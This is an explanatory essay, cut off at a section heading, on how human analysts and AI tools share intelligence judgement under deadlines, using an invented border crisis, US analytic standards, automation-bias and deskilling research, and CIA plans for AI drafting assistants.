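# Human analysts and AI in intelligence judgement under time pressure and incomplete data

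## How intelligence judgements are made and where AI enters the work

Intelligence analysis turns partial information about foreign states, armed groups and events into judgements that a government can use. Analysts use raw reports, images and intercepts to produce finished intelligence, which is an assessment for a decision-maker, whom they call the customer. All-source analysis combines every kind of information on one question, both secret and open.

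Software has helped with parts of this work for decades, but large language models, which produce text in response to written requests, can also write the sentences that state a judgement. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) listed uses that agencies had adopted or were developing, including translation, image recognition, the ranking of tips to the FBI, and a chatbot-style tool that the CIA's open-source arm had launched for its analysts. Following one question from a policymaker's request to the finished answer makes it easier to discuss which of the remaining tasks a machine could take over.

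### From a request to raw reports

In an invented case, Norland has moved two armoured divisions to within forty kilometres of its border with Estmark and announced an exercise. On Monday morning the US national security adviser asks whether the move is an exercise or the start of an invasion. She wants an answer before a meeting on Wednesday afternoon.

The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides the work from request to answer into five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. In practice, the steps overlap, and analysts go back to collectors for more information while they are already writing.

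Planning breaks the adviser's question into smaller ones that evidence can settle, such as whether Norland has moved field hospitals and blood supplies forward, whether it has recalled reservists, and whether the units carry more ammunition than an exercise needs. This stage is formal for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative assessment that US agencies write together. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior official, a congressional committee chair or a military commander can request one, and the Director of National Intelligence authorises it. A senior specialist then circulates terms of reference, which set out the key questions, the drafting duties and the schedule.

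An intelligence estimate takes two to three weeks on a fast track, four to eight weeks on a normal one and two months or more on a long one, according to a 2004 Senate inquiry cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months. The adviser has allowed two days, so she will get something shorter than an estimate. At the short end of the range is the Defense Intelligence Digest Note, typically a single paragraph, which alerts policymakers to a development without assessing what will come of it. James Kwoun, an Army officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency, describes it in *The Limits of Intuition*, published by War on the Rocks.

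The agencies now point satellites and intercept stations at the border, question human sources, and gather news reports, social media posts and commercial imagery. Government Executive's *Producing Intelligence* (2003) describes processing, the step between collection and analysis, as decryption, translation and the sifting of masses of data. Part of the sifting is triage, which means choosing what an analyst sees first and what nobody opens. The choice is unavoidable at present volumes. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* reports that the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping took in 70,000 new data points a second in 2023. This pressure is not new. In an undated memo about a refresher course for analysts, a senior CIA manager complained that information was growing exponentially and that there was far less time between a question to the field and the finished analysis.

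### Why the picture stays incomplete

Analysts can have a great deal of data and still lack the information they need most. Three people in Norland's capital may know whether the divisions will cross the border, and none of them talks to a foreign service. Satellites can photograph the tanks, but analysts have to infer what Norland intends to do with them. The gap in information was even wider before the Iraq war. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, US agencies had no human source in Iraq reporting on weapons of mass destruction after UN weapons inspectors left in 1998.

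Analysts sometimes lack information that their own government already holds. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), written by the agency's analysts, gives an example from an assessment their colleagues had produced in a hurry. One highly classified report was central to the assessment's most disputed judgement, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, but most contributors and reviewers gained access to the report only at the single meeting called to settle the text. The CIA had collected the information in July 2016 but did not issue it in its regular reporting until the week of 19 December, days before the assessment was published.

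Several reports can seem to confirm a claim when they all come from one source. Suppose a Norland colonel tells a diplomat that the troops will go home on Friday. The diplomat sends a cable, an allied service summarises the cable, and a newspaper prints a leak from the embassy. An analyst now has three reports that all originate with the colonel. Unless she traces each of them back, she will treat his claim as well attested, and software that counts agreeing documents will make the same mistake faster.

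Deception also complicates the judgement. Norland's planners know that satellites pass overhead. If they mean to invade, they can use an exercise as cover, and if they only want to frighten Estmark into concessions, they will park the field hospitals where everyone can photograph them. In either case, Norland has arranged part of the evidence. Even a genuine report can be ambiguous. A senior CIA operations officer said of one clause in the 2016 report that "five people read it five ways".

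### Analysis and the American standards

The analyst on the Norland desk starts with possible explanations for what she sees: an exercise, an invasion or a bluff. She then looks for evidence that fits one of them and counts against the others. Tanks near the border fit all three, so they do little to help her choose. Blood supplies are harder to explain as part of an exercise because they spoil.

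Assumptions cause many of the errors at this stage. Kwoun gives a hypothetical case similar to Norland's. Analysts know that an adversary has issued upgraded tanks only to its elite divisions, and they assume this will continue. When collectors detect four upgraded tanks in a larger movement, the analysts tell their commander that an elite division is arriving, but the adversary has begun giving a few of these tanks to ordinary divisions. If the analysts had stated their assumption, the commander could have sent collectors to test it.

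Senate investigators found that the analysts behind the October 2002 estimate on Iraq took it for granted that the country possessed weapons of mass destruction (WMD), let this belief outweigh a neutral reading of the reports, and treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive. The presidential WMD Commission later called many of the basic processes for producing reliable intelligence "broken or underutilized". The Iraq failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to write analytic standards into law in 2004, and Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 followed in 2007. The number of tradecraft standards grew from four to eight and then to nine (National Intelligence University, 2024).

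The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and informed by all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of analytic tradecraft, the working methods by which analysts source, reason about and express a judgement. In brief, analysts must:

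1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, including possible deception;
2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. keep reported information apart from their own assumptions and judgements;
4. assess plausible alternatives;
5. make the work relevant to the customer and address its implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones or agrees with them;
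8. make the most accurate judgement the evidence allows, without dodging hard calls;
9. use maps, charts and images where these help.

Timeliness and completeness often conflict, and ODNI lets agencies balance them by applying the standards in a way that suits each product's purpose, sources, deadline and customers. According to Kwoun, the Defense Intelligence Agency enforces some standards less strictly in a crisis cell but keeps the standards themselves. An analyst with two days to write a paper on Norland can therefore describe the sources only briefly, but should still tell the adviser if the whole argument depends on one assumption, such as that Norland would not attack without its reservists.

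### Likelihood and confidence

The analyst must now write a key judgement, a main conclusion stated with its likelihood. Loose wording can leave readers unsure how likely the conclusion is. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's analytic practice, describes an estimate of Soviet intentions towards Yugoslavia that used the phrase "serious possibility". A few days after it appeared, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff, who had read it closely but could not tell what odds the phrase stood for, asked Kent. Kent's own figure was about 65 to 35.

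ODNI's remedy is a fixed scale with two interchangeable sets of terms.

| Likelihood term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

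Analysts who mix the two sets of terms must add a note that the terms mean the same. The bands are wide, and a customer can easily misread them. For example, "unlikely" covers a risk of up to 45 per cent, and few governments would ignore a 45 per cent risk of invasion.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while analytic confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgement. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so the Norland paper needs two sentences: "Norland is unlikely to invade Estmark in the next two weeks. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we have no source in the general staff and Norland may have staged some of the activity we can see."

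A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2008) doubted that likelihood and confidence can be separated. The 2007 Iran estimate expressed "low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material, and he asked how evidence that inspires so little confidence could make anything probable. An analyst with one shaky report may still think an event more likely than not, and can state low confidence to warn the customer that the next report could change that probability substantially. But the writer also feared that officials would treat such language as permission to disregard an estimate they disliked, and stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences does not prevent that.

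The confidence scale is also looser than the likelihood scale. The 2002 Iraq estimate used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University, and ICD 203 still doesn't define high, moderate and low confidence. The 2016 election assessment defined them in an annex. High confidence generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources, and moderate confidence meant credible and plausible information without enough corroboration. Using those definitions, the CIA and FBI had high confidence in the claim that Putin "aspired" to help Trump, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence because so few sources supported it. The CIA's reviewers later sided with the NSA.

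### Coordination, review and delivery

The Norland draft next goes to other agencies. For a full estimate, their representatives go through the text line by line, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* says this process can be "quite lengthy", but it gives specialists a chance to raise doubts. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and questioned whether a large order of aluminium tubes was for centrifuges. The Air Force's intelligence director thought Iraq's drones were unlikely to carry biological agents. Both objections appeared as footnotes to an estimate whose main judgements mostly proved wrong.

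Coordination works only if agencies take part. Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026) excerpts a news report in which officials said that in 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the body that manages estimates. One official said the CIA had recently resumed co-writing some of them, and a CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully".

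Editors and senior officials then review the paper. They check whether the sources support its claims, whether the main message comes first, and whether the paper contradicts recent ones. For estimates, the CIA's clandestine service vets the human sources, and a board of senior agency representatives gives final approval.

Time pressure can change what reviewers check. In 2016 the CIA's lead authors had less than a week to draft a kind of paper that can ordinarily take months, and less than two days to coordinate it formally with other agencies. The 2025 reviewers concluded that the rush, along with the use of paper copies carried by courier, had probably led colleagues to check wording and sourcing rather than propose larger changes to the argument. The lead authors explored no alternative scenario and left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent. The case is politically charged,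 and CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the review, but the reviewers also judged much of the paper's tradecraft robust. This is only one agency's account of one paper, but it is plausible that deadlines have this effect, because developing a missing hypothesis may take days, while correcting a word takes a minute.

On Wednesday the adviser receives two pages and can put questions to a briefer. She is free to reject the judgement. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, the agencies' flagship publication, writes that analysts inform policymakers, who make the decisions.

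### Where AI can enter

An agency could use AI at almost any point on this path. The point it chooses affects both the consequences of an error and the chance that a reader of the finished paper would notice it.

| Point of entry | An error in the Norland case, and its effect on the judgement | Could a later reader see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | "Advance if attacked" becomes "advance". The analyst reasons soundly from a false report. | Only by going back to the original, with the language to read it. |
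| Triage | A report on blood supplies ranks too low for anyone to open. The likelihood of invasion comes out too low. | Hardly ever. No footnote exists for a report that nobody read. |
| Search | The query misses reports that use a division's old name. The analyst takes silence for absence. | With difficulty: the reader needs the same access and better search terms. |
| Summary | "A second-hand source claims" drops out. Weak evidence looks strong, and confidence rises. | Yes, if the summary cites the report and the reader opens it. |
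| Hypothesis generation | The list has exercise and invasion but no bluff. The analyst forces evidence of a bluff into the wrong box. | A specialist may miss the third option on the page. The customer probably will not. |
| Drafting | An assumption appears as a fact, or "unlikely" becomes "very unlikely". The error goes straight into the key judgement. | Often, for a claim with a citation. Rarely, for a shift of emphasis. |
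| Checking | The software passes a draft with a false citation. An old error survives, and reviewers relax. | Poorly. The paper looks the same whether the check worked or failed. |
| Release | An alert goes out with an earlier error in it. The customer acts before anyone corrects it. | Perhaps at once, but too late to stop the first decision. |

Errors made early in the intelligence process are the hardest to detect, because later readers see the evidence but not the choices that produced it. Yet these early tasks look the most clerical. An agency that worries only about machine-written prose would focus on text its editors already check and could overlook the earlier errors.

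Summarising falls near the boundary between clerical work and judgement. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over at the roadside. A tool that condenses this to "drove evasively" replaces the facts with an inference, and ICD 203 requires analysts to distinguish the two. McMahon would require a generative tool to cite its source documents, mark exact quotations and separate fact from characterisation, so that an analyst could retrace each step. If the tool offers alternative judgements, it would also have to explain why each is weaker than the main one.

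Citations help account for material that appears in a report. In December 2024, ODNI set rules for citing public and commercial information, including services that run on AI, Federal News Network reported. Disclosure is harder when AI was used earlier in the process. McMahon points out that an analyst may not know when or how a tool shaped the findings she starts from, and so cannot disclose it. He also observes that ICD 203 has no explicit language on technology in analysis. AI has its own directive, ICD 505, which appears in the archived list of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

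AI can be used to check an analyst's judgement as well as to proofread. Another contributor to The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts ask a language model with access to the same reporting to estimate the likelihood of an event, then compare its estimate with theirs. He tried a public version of the exercise on a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, and ChatGPT put the chance at 30 to 50 per cent. A gap between the two estimates is a good reason to reconsider the judgement. Agreement is less informative, because a model and an analyst who have both read the colonel's story three times can both be wrong.

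### The person's place in the process

Discussions of control often describe two arrangements. With a human in the loop, nothing goes forward until a person approves it, as when an editor reads the Norland alert and presses send. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, as when alerts go out every ten minutes and a watch officer can stop or recall them. A machine-generated product is an intelligence product that an agency makes or sends out without an analyst handling that item.

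Either arrangement can fail through automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves and to look less hard for other evidence. An analyst shows this bias if she sees "exercise, 87 per cent" on her screen and stops reading intercepts. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when she overlooks ammunition trains that drew no alert. She makes a commission error when she follows wrong machine advice despite available contrary evidence, as when she accepts the label "exercise" with an intercept about live ammunition open on her desk. In both cases she would still sign the paper, so a reader cannot judge from her signature alone how closely she looked.

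Views differ on how much of the work the analyst must do herself. Some hold that analysts should do the reasoning and AI should only support it, so she would judge whether the evidence points to an exercise or an invasion, while software translates, searches and perhaps criticises her draft. Others would let AI write the Norland assessment if an analyst checks and signs it, an approach that would suit the AI co-workers the CIA plans. The most permissive view is that some intelligence, such as a routine alert about vehicles at the border, can reach its users without going through an analyst.

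## The view that analysts should do the reasoning and AI should only support it

Supporters of this view mostly accept software that translates a cable or finds an old report, but they want analysts to decide what the question is, which explanations could fit the evidence and how sure to be. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Debora Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argues that AI has already entered this reasoning. Her research note appeared in the June issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, and gives her own opinion rather than the government's.

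### How AI frames a question

According to Pfaff, earlier technology mostly changed what went into analysis. Better sensors and faster computers gave analysts more to read, but people still debated the evidence and wrote up their conclusions. A language model can also suggest hypotheses, summarise the evidence and build a narrative around it. Pfaff therefore calls it a "co-author of analytic reasoning". She says it influences analysts early, while they are still working out what the problem is and what the options are.

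The Norland analyst could meet this influence within her first hour. Suppose she asks the agency's tool on Monday for signs that the exercise might turn into an invasion. It returns a sensible list of indicators and sorts the morning's reports under them. Every entry is accurate, but she is now choosing between an exercise and an invasion, and has stopped considering a bluff before she starts writing. A colleague's remark could have had the same effect, but Pfaff argues that a model can influence the reasoning repeatedly, with a consistency, memory and scale that colleagues lack. If it supplies the indicators on Monday, the summaries on Tuesday and a draft that night, each will agree with the last, and the analyst may mistake the agreement for corroboration.

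Pfaff describes the result as a change of role, from sole sensemaker to "arbiter of synthetic cognition". An arbiter judges only the proposals she is given. An article on military targeting in War on the Rocks describes a similar problem, a "triage trap" in which software filters out competing hypotheses and shows a commander one best target, which he can only approve. Training in scepticism can help with ordinary automation bias, where people discount alternatives they can see, but it helps much less when an alternative never appears. The article recommends that doctrine require systems to show rival hypotheses and uncertainty, even if this slows them down. The same rule would suit a tool that sorts reports on Norland.

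Two parts of Pfaff's case are weaker. She holds that AI cannot think, and mentions that a language model, if asked, will describe itself as unable to generate new knowledge. A model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do. Her argument about framing holds even if AI can think, because analysts would defer even more readily to a model that usually reasoned well. She also counts rapidly filtering large datasets among the tasks that suit AI, but an agency that lets AI do this filtering also lets it do some of the framing.

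### Pfaff's five recommendations

Pfaff thinks current tradecraft cannot answer basic questions about machine-sourced judgements, such as how to validate them or how to audit AI's influence. She proposes five changes:

1. **Disclosure.** Analysts would separate AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used.
2. **Human-centred tradecraft.** Agencies would require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for testing an argument, such as scoring each piece of evidence against every hypothesis.
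3. **Several ways of thinking.** Analysts would combine more than one AI model with human judgement, so that the tools do not all push towards the same answer.
4. **Training.** Analysts would learn how models invent facts, carry biases and express too much confidence.
5. **Audit.** Agencies would keep logs, add validation steps and review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

None of these takes AI out of the reasoning, and the third would bring more models into it. Pfaff's position is therefore more permissive than the simple view that analysts should reason and AI should support them. She accepts that AI will influence analysts' thinking and wants agencies to govern that influence.

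Under a two-day deadline, the recommendation to log prompts would be easier to follow than the one to use devil's advocacy, because software can log prompts without taking any of the analyst's time. Devil's advocacy needs a second person with the right clearances and several free hours, and analysts explored no alternative scenario in the 2016 election assessment even without a language model speeding up their work. Devil's advocacy protects human reasoning most directly, but a busy office will drop it first. An agency that saves hours by using AI to search and translate could reserve some of them for devil's advocacy.

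As McMahon noted, an analyst may not know how a tool shaped her findings, which limits what she can disclose. But a saved prompt would at least let a reviewer see that the Norland analyst had asked only about invasion.

### Speed, legibility and the choice of posture

Analysts may also reason less carefully because of what their working environment rewards. Justin Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo* (2026), another essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, argues that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and "epistemic restraint" harder to sustain. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, regards these pressures as structural rather than intentional and says they rarely show up as an immediate error.

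He calls these pressures selection effects. Suppose the Norland desk publishes on a platform with a headline box, a map and a count of readers. "Norland is probably exercising" fits the box better and draws more readers than "We cannot yet tell, and these three things would settle it", though on Monday the second may be the better judgement. Over a year, the analysts see which items get attention and write more of them, without anyone ordering them to sound surer than they are. A drafting tool that produces a fluent paragraph in seconds makes the confident version even easier to write.

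Edmondson recommends making "posture choice" explicit, by which he appears to mean the choice between working at the platform's pace and holding back until the analyst understands more. On Norland, the team could decide on Monday to issue quick factual updates on troop movements but withhold any judgement of intent until Tuesday evening, and tell the adviser so. Edmondson expects explicit choices to strengthen professional discipline and reduce the risk of failure before it emerges at scale. Stating the posture would also show the customer how the agency had balanced timeliness against completeness. Without an explicit choice, the deadline and the software might determine that balance by default.

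### Anchoring on a first draft

Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial figure or statement and adjust it too little. An AI draft gives the analyst such a starting point before she has formed her own. If the Norland draft opens with "Norland is likely conducting an exercise", she may change "likely" to "very likely", add a source and cut a weak paragraph. After all this work she feels that she has tested the draft, but she has only improved one answer. To reach a different one, she would have to throw away a page that already reads well.

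Pfaff adds that machine assessments sound authoritative, and that an analyst under time pressure or a heavy workload may accept them uncritically. Laboratory studies of automation bias provide some evidence about how often this happens. However often it does, the analyst can guard against it by writing down her hypotheses and their rough likelihoods before she opens the draft. Ten minutes of this on Monday would have kept the bluff on the list of hypotheses and given her a record to check how far the draft had changed her judgement.

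### Convergence on the same answer

When many analysts consult the same model, their errors are no longer independent. As an invented example, suppose that five analysts in different agencies each have a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a bluff. If they work independently, all five will overlook it in about one case in 400. If a model overlooks it only 10 per cent of the time and all five take their list of hypotheses from that model, they will all miss the bluff in one case in ten. Real analysts are never fully independent, since they share training and read the same reports. Even so, a tool that improves each analyst's judgement can make the group more likely to miss something.

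Coordination between agencies would then give false reassurance. The five drafts brought to the meeting would agree, but their agreement would not be independent confirmation, much as the three reports that reached the analyst all came from one remark by the Norland colonel.

An adversary may also exploit this sameness. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) considers CIA officers who use AI to plan routes that expose anyone following them. The opposing security service can use the same tools to predict those routes. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, advises officers to keep using the tools but to add "independent, idiosyncratic, human judgment". He is writing about collecting secrets, but the reasoning also applies to analysis. If Norland's planners can guess which model Estmark's allies use, they can test different field hospital placements on a similar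 model and choose one that it labels an exercise.

Pfaff's answer is to use several models. This will help where their errors differ, but less where they were trained on much the same text, and not at all when they are all given the same planted report.

### Dissent and mentoring

Dissent requires an analyst who has reached a different view and can defend it. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau could object to the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes because its analysts had examined the question for themselves. Pfaff fears that generative models will push analysts towards the most common interpretation, which conflicts with standards that value dissent. A model can write a dissent on request, and a junior analyst may find it easier to ask for the case against her chief's opinion than to argue it herself. But if she doesn't believe the result, she is unlikely to keep defending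 it when others in a meeting disagree.

Mentoring suffers in a similar way. Suppose a new analyst writes that Norland "would not attack without its reservists", and her senior colleague writes "How do we know?" in the margin. She spends an afternoon on the question and discovers that the claim rests on one war twenty years ago. If a model wrote the sentence, she never held the belief herself and may pass the question back to the model. The paper improves, but she learns little. Pfaff argues that AI co-authorship reduces this back-and-forth, through which junior analysts learn to think analytically and develop judgement.

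Medical writers describe the same danger. *Ontological deskilling* (2026), a paper on clinical expertise, summarises the concern that trainees who delegate tasks miss the repetition and correction that consolidate a skill. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, uses the term "never-skilling" for people who come to rely on AI before developing core competence. An intelligence agency may not discover that its analysts lack these skills for a decade, when it needs senior reviewers and the people it has promoted have mostly corrected machine drafts.

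### Skill loss and the evidence from colonoscopy

Pfaff asks how agencies can prevent skill deterioration but offers no measurements of it. The best field evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examined doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Its main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

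In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool's introduction, to give doctors time to get used to it. They then compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

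| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even with the tool on, doctors did no better than before it was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who grow used to decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

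The study's design cannot establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in periods of similar length. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas with or without AI, and the patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. The rate fell most at the centre where it had started highest, as tends to happen by chance after an unusually good quarter. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

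Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London and an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation and calls the finding an early signal. Its search found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

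Later results have been more reassuring. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023, after it had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Among 4,712 patients, they found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. However, doctors could have improved through ordinary practice over those three years, which may have hidden some loss of skill.

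*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, is the closest later test. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, that share went from 28.3 per cent before AI to 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it went from 31.9 to 39.5 and then 36.3 per cent. Neither group showed a significant change between the first phase and the last. The study could still have missed a moderate loss of skill, because the range of uncertainty for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

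The two studies also tested different conditions. Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors after the AI had been permanently removed, while the Polish doctors switched between days with it and days without. Pedersen's team, which shares a member with the Polish one, suggests that the effect may fade once people stop using the tool. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its AI, but intelligence analysts are more likely to resemble the Polish doctors. They would use AI on most days and then have to read a closely held report that the tool isn't allowed to access, like the one at the centre of the 2016 assessment.

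Spotting a polyp also differs from judging Norland's intentions because it is a visual task that takes seconds, and a laboratory can test the tissue afterwards. An analyst may wait years to learn whether she was right, or never learn, so her agency would find a loss of skill much harder to measure. The studies make skill loss a reasonable concern but don't establish its size. They justify a low-effort precaution such as the periodic "AI-off" practice that the transplant society recommends. In an intelligence agency, each analyst could regularly write a short assessment without AI and have a senior colleague mark it.

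### The cost of keeping AI out

Unaided analysts make all these mistakes too. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published long before chatbots existed, devotes five chapters to cognitive biases, including biases in how people evaluate evidence and estimate probabilities. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, analysts anchored on the assumption that the weapons existed, and most agencies converged on it without any shared software. Missing a report on Norland's blood supplies harms the assessment just as much when nobody had time to open it as when an algorithm ranked it last.

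In colonoscopy too, a hospital that withheld AI to protect its doctors' skills could miss growths it would otherwise have caught. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that doctors with an AI device found more adenomas whatever their skill, based on more than 334,000 examinations in the US veterans' health system. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also found more polyps while they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues partly counter this evidence by arguing that if exposure to AI lowers doctors' unaided performance, trials comparing examinations with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, though their data cannot show by how much.

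Supporters of human reasoning can reply that the objection affects when an analyst should use AI, but doesn't give her a reason to start with its answer. She can form her own view of Norland and then ask a model for hypotheses she has missed, reports that contradict her and the weakest step in her argument. This order keeps much of the benefit of AI and makes her less likely to anchor on the model's answer. It also preserves some variety among analysts, which makes their mistakes easier to catch. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, which advocates faster modernisation, also argues that trusted analytic judgement, validation and expertise will become more valuable as information moves faster.

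The reply works less well when the problem is the volume of reports. An analyst can put off reading a machine's draft, but she cannot form a first view from reports she has no time to find, so software will choose much of her evidence even if she does all the reasoning herself. An agency can check the software's choices by having someone read a random sample of the low-ranked reports each day. On the Norland desk, twenty reports might take an hour. If two of them matter, the analyst knows that the ranking is unsafe while she still has time to search again.

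## The view that AI can draft assessments if an analyst checks and signs them

An agency that uses AI to draft assessments as well as sort information has to check the drafts too. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into the platforms its analysts use, but that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, these tools would draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to review.

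Whether he is right depends on who reaches a conclusion first. If the Norland analyst decides that an invasion is unlikely and asks the tool to put this in two clear sentences, it is editing her judgement. If she asks what conclusion the reports support and it proposes "unlikely", it has supplied the judgement and she is reviewing it. The duties Ellis listed would cover both cases. Supporters of machine drafting can accept even a machine's conclusion, as long as an analyst tests it, changes it where necessary and signs the paper.

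### What the CIA uses and what it plans

By October 2024 the CIA was using AI for triage, translation and transcription, according to the Aspen Institute (2024). The agency's best-known AI tool, OSIRIS, was built by its open-source arm and uses a language model to summarise large amounts of public information. The Cipher Brief reports that analysts can also ask it questions through a chatbot.

The AI co-workers for drafting are still a plan. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes Ellis as saying that they will be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, or by about April 2028. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate one intelligence report, but one report does not show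 that machine drafting is routine.

Officials say people will keep making the important decisions. Government Executive (2026) reported that the AI co-workers would help with basic tasks and that humans would remain in the process. Lakshmi Raman, speaking as the CIA's chief AI officer, made a similar point about decisions, risk and intent in GovCIO's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*.

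The plan to have AI draft assessments goes further than earlier proposals. Around 2020, *The Analytic Edge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggested that software could write summaries of political and battlefield news for analysts to update and refine. Those summaries mostly repeated media reports, so an analyst could check them against the originals. A key judgement goes beyond what any report says, so an analyst can't check it by that comparison alone.

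The agency's leaders also feel pressure to hurry. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying, "We have to move fast." In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier warns that without change the US agencies could become obsolete before they notice. These are reasons to try machine drafting soon, but they don't show that the drafts will be reliable.

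### The case for machine drafts

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) makes the fullest argument for bringing AI into each stage of analysts' work. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, wrote it with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute after workshops in Washington and Canberra with intelligence practitioners and technologists. At the time, many managers had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. SCSP thought their concerns well founded but urged them to plan for the models of three to five years later. The paper's account of where analysts lose time and miss evidence has aged better than its list of technical weaknesses, which describes the models of early 2024.

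Analysts usually rest a central argument on a few strong pieces of evidence. They gather and weigh this evidence largely by hand, and can easily miss a report that complicates or contradicts the argument. A model can search far more material, but SCSP was too optimistic in expecting an analyst working with one to draw "effortlessly" on recent, relevant and reputable information. Even if a model finds the Norland reports that mention reservists, somebody still has to know which of their sources has been wrong before.

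Machine drafting could also help analysts use methods they often skip. SCSP observes that structured analytic techniques take time, so many analysts leave them out when they don't consider them necessary. A tool could compare every report on Norland against the exercise, invasion and bluff hypotheses in minutes, giving the analyst a table to review and challenge on Monday afternoon.

AI might help with review as much as with drafting. The workshop participants called editing and review a core function of intelligence work, but a slow and inefficient one. SCSP thought a model trained on an agency's style guide could save analysts and managers hours. If software had handled the wording of the 2016 election assessment, the hurried colleagues who read it might have spent more time on its argument, or they might equally have finished sooner.

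The practitioners did not want software to screen out all but the most relevant reports, because analysts build expertise by reading material at the edge of their subject. This warning about triage also applies to drafting. An analyst who has read only the tool's selection knows less about Norland and is less likely to notice when a well-written draft is wrong.

### Deciding what to delegate

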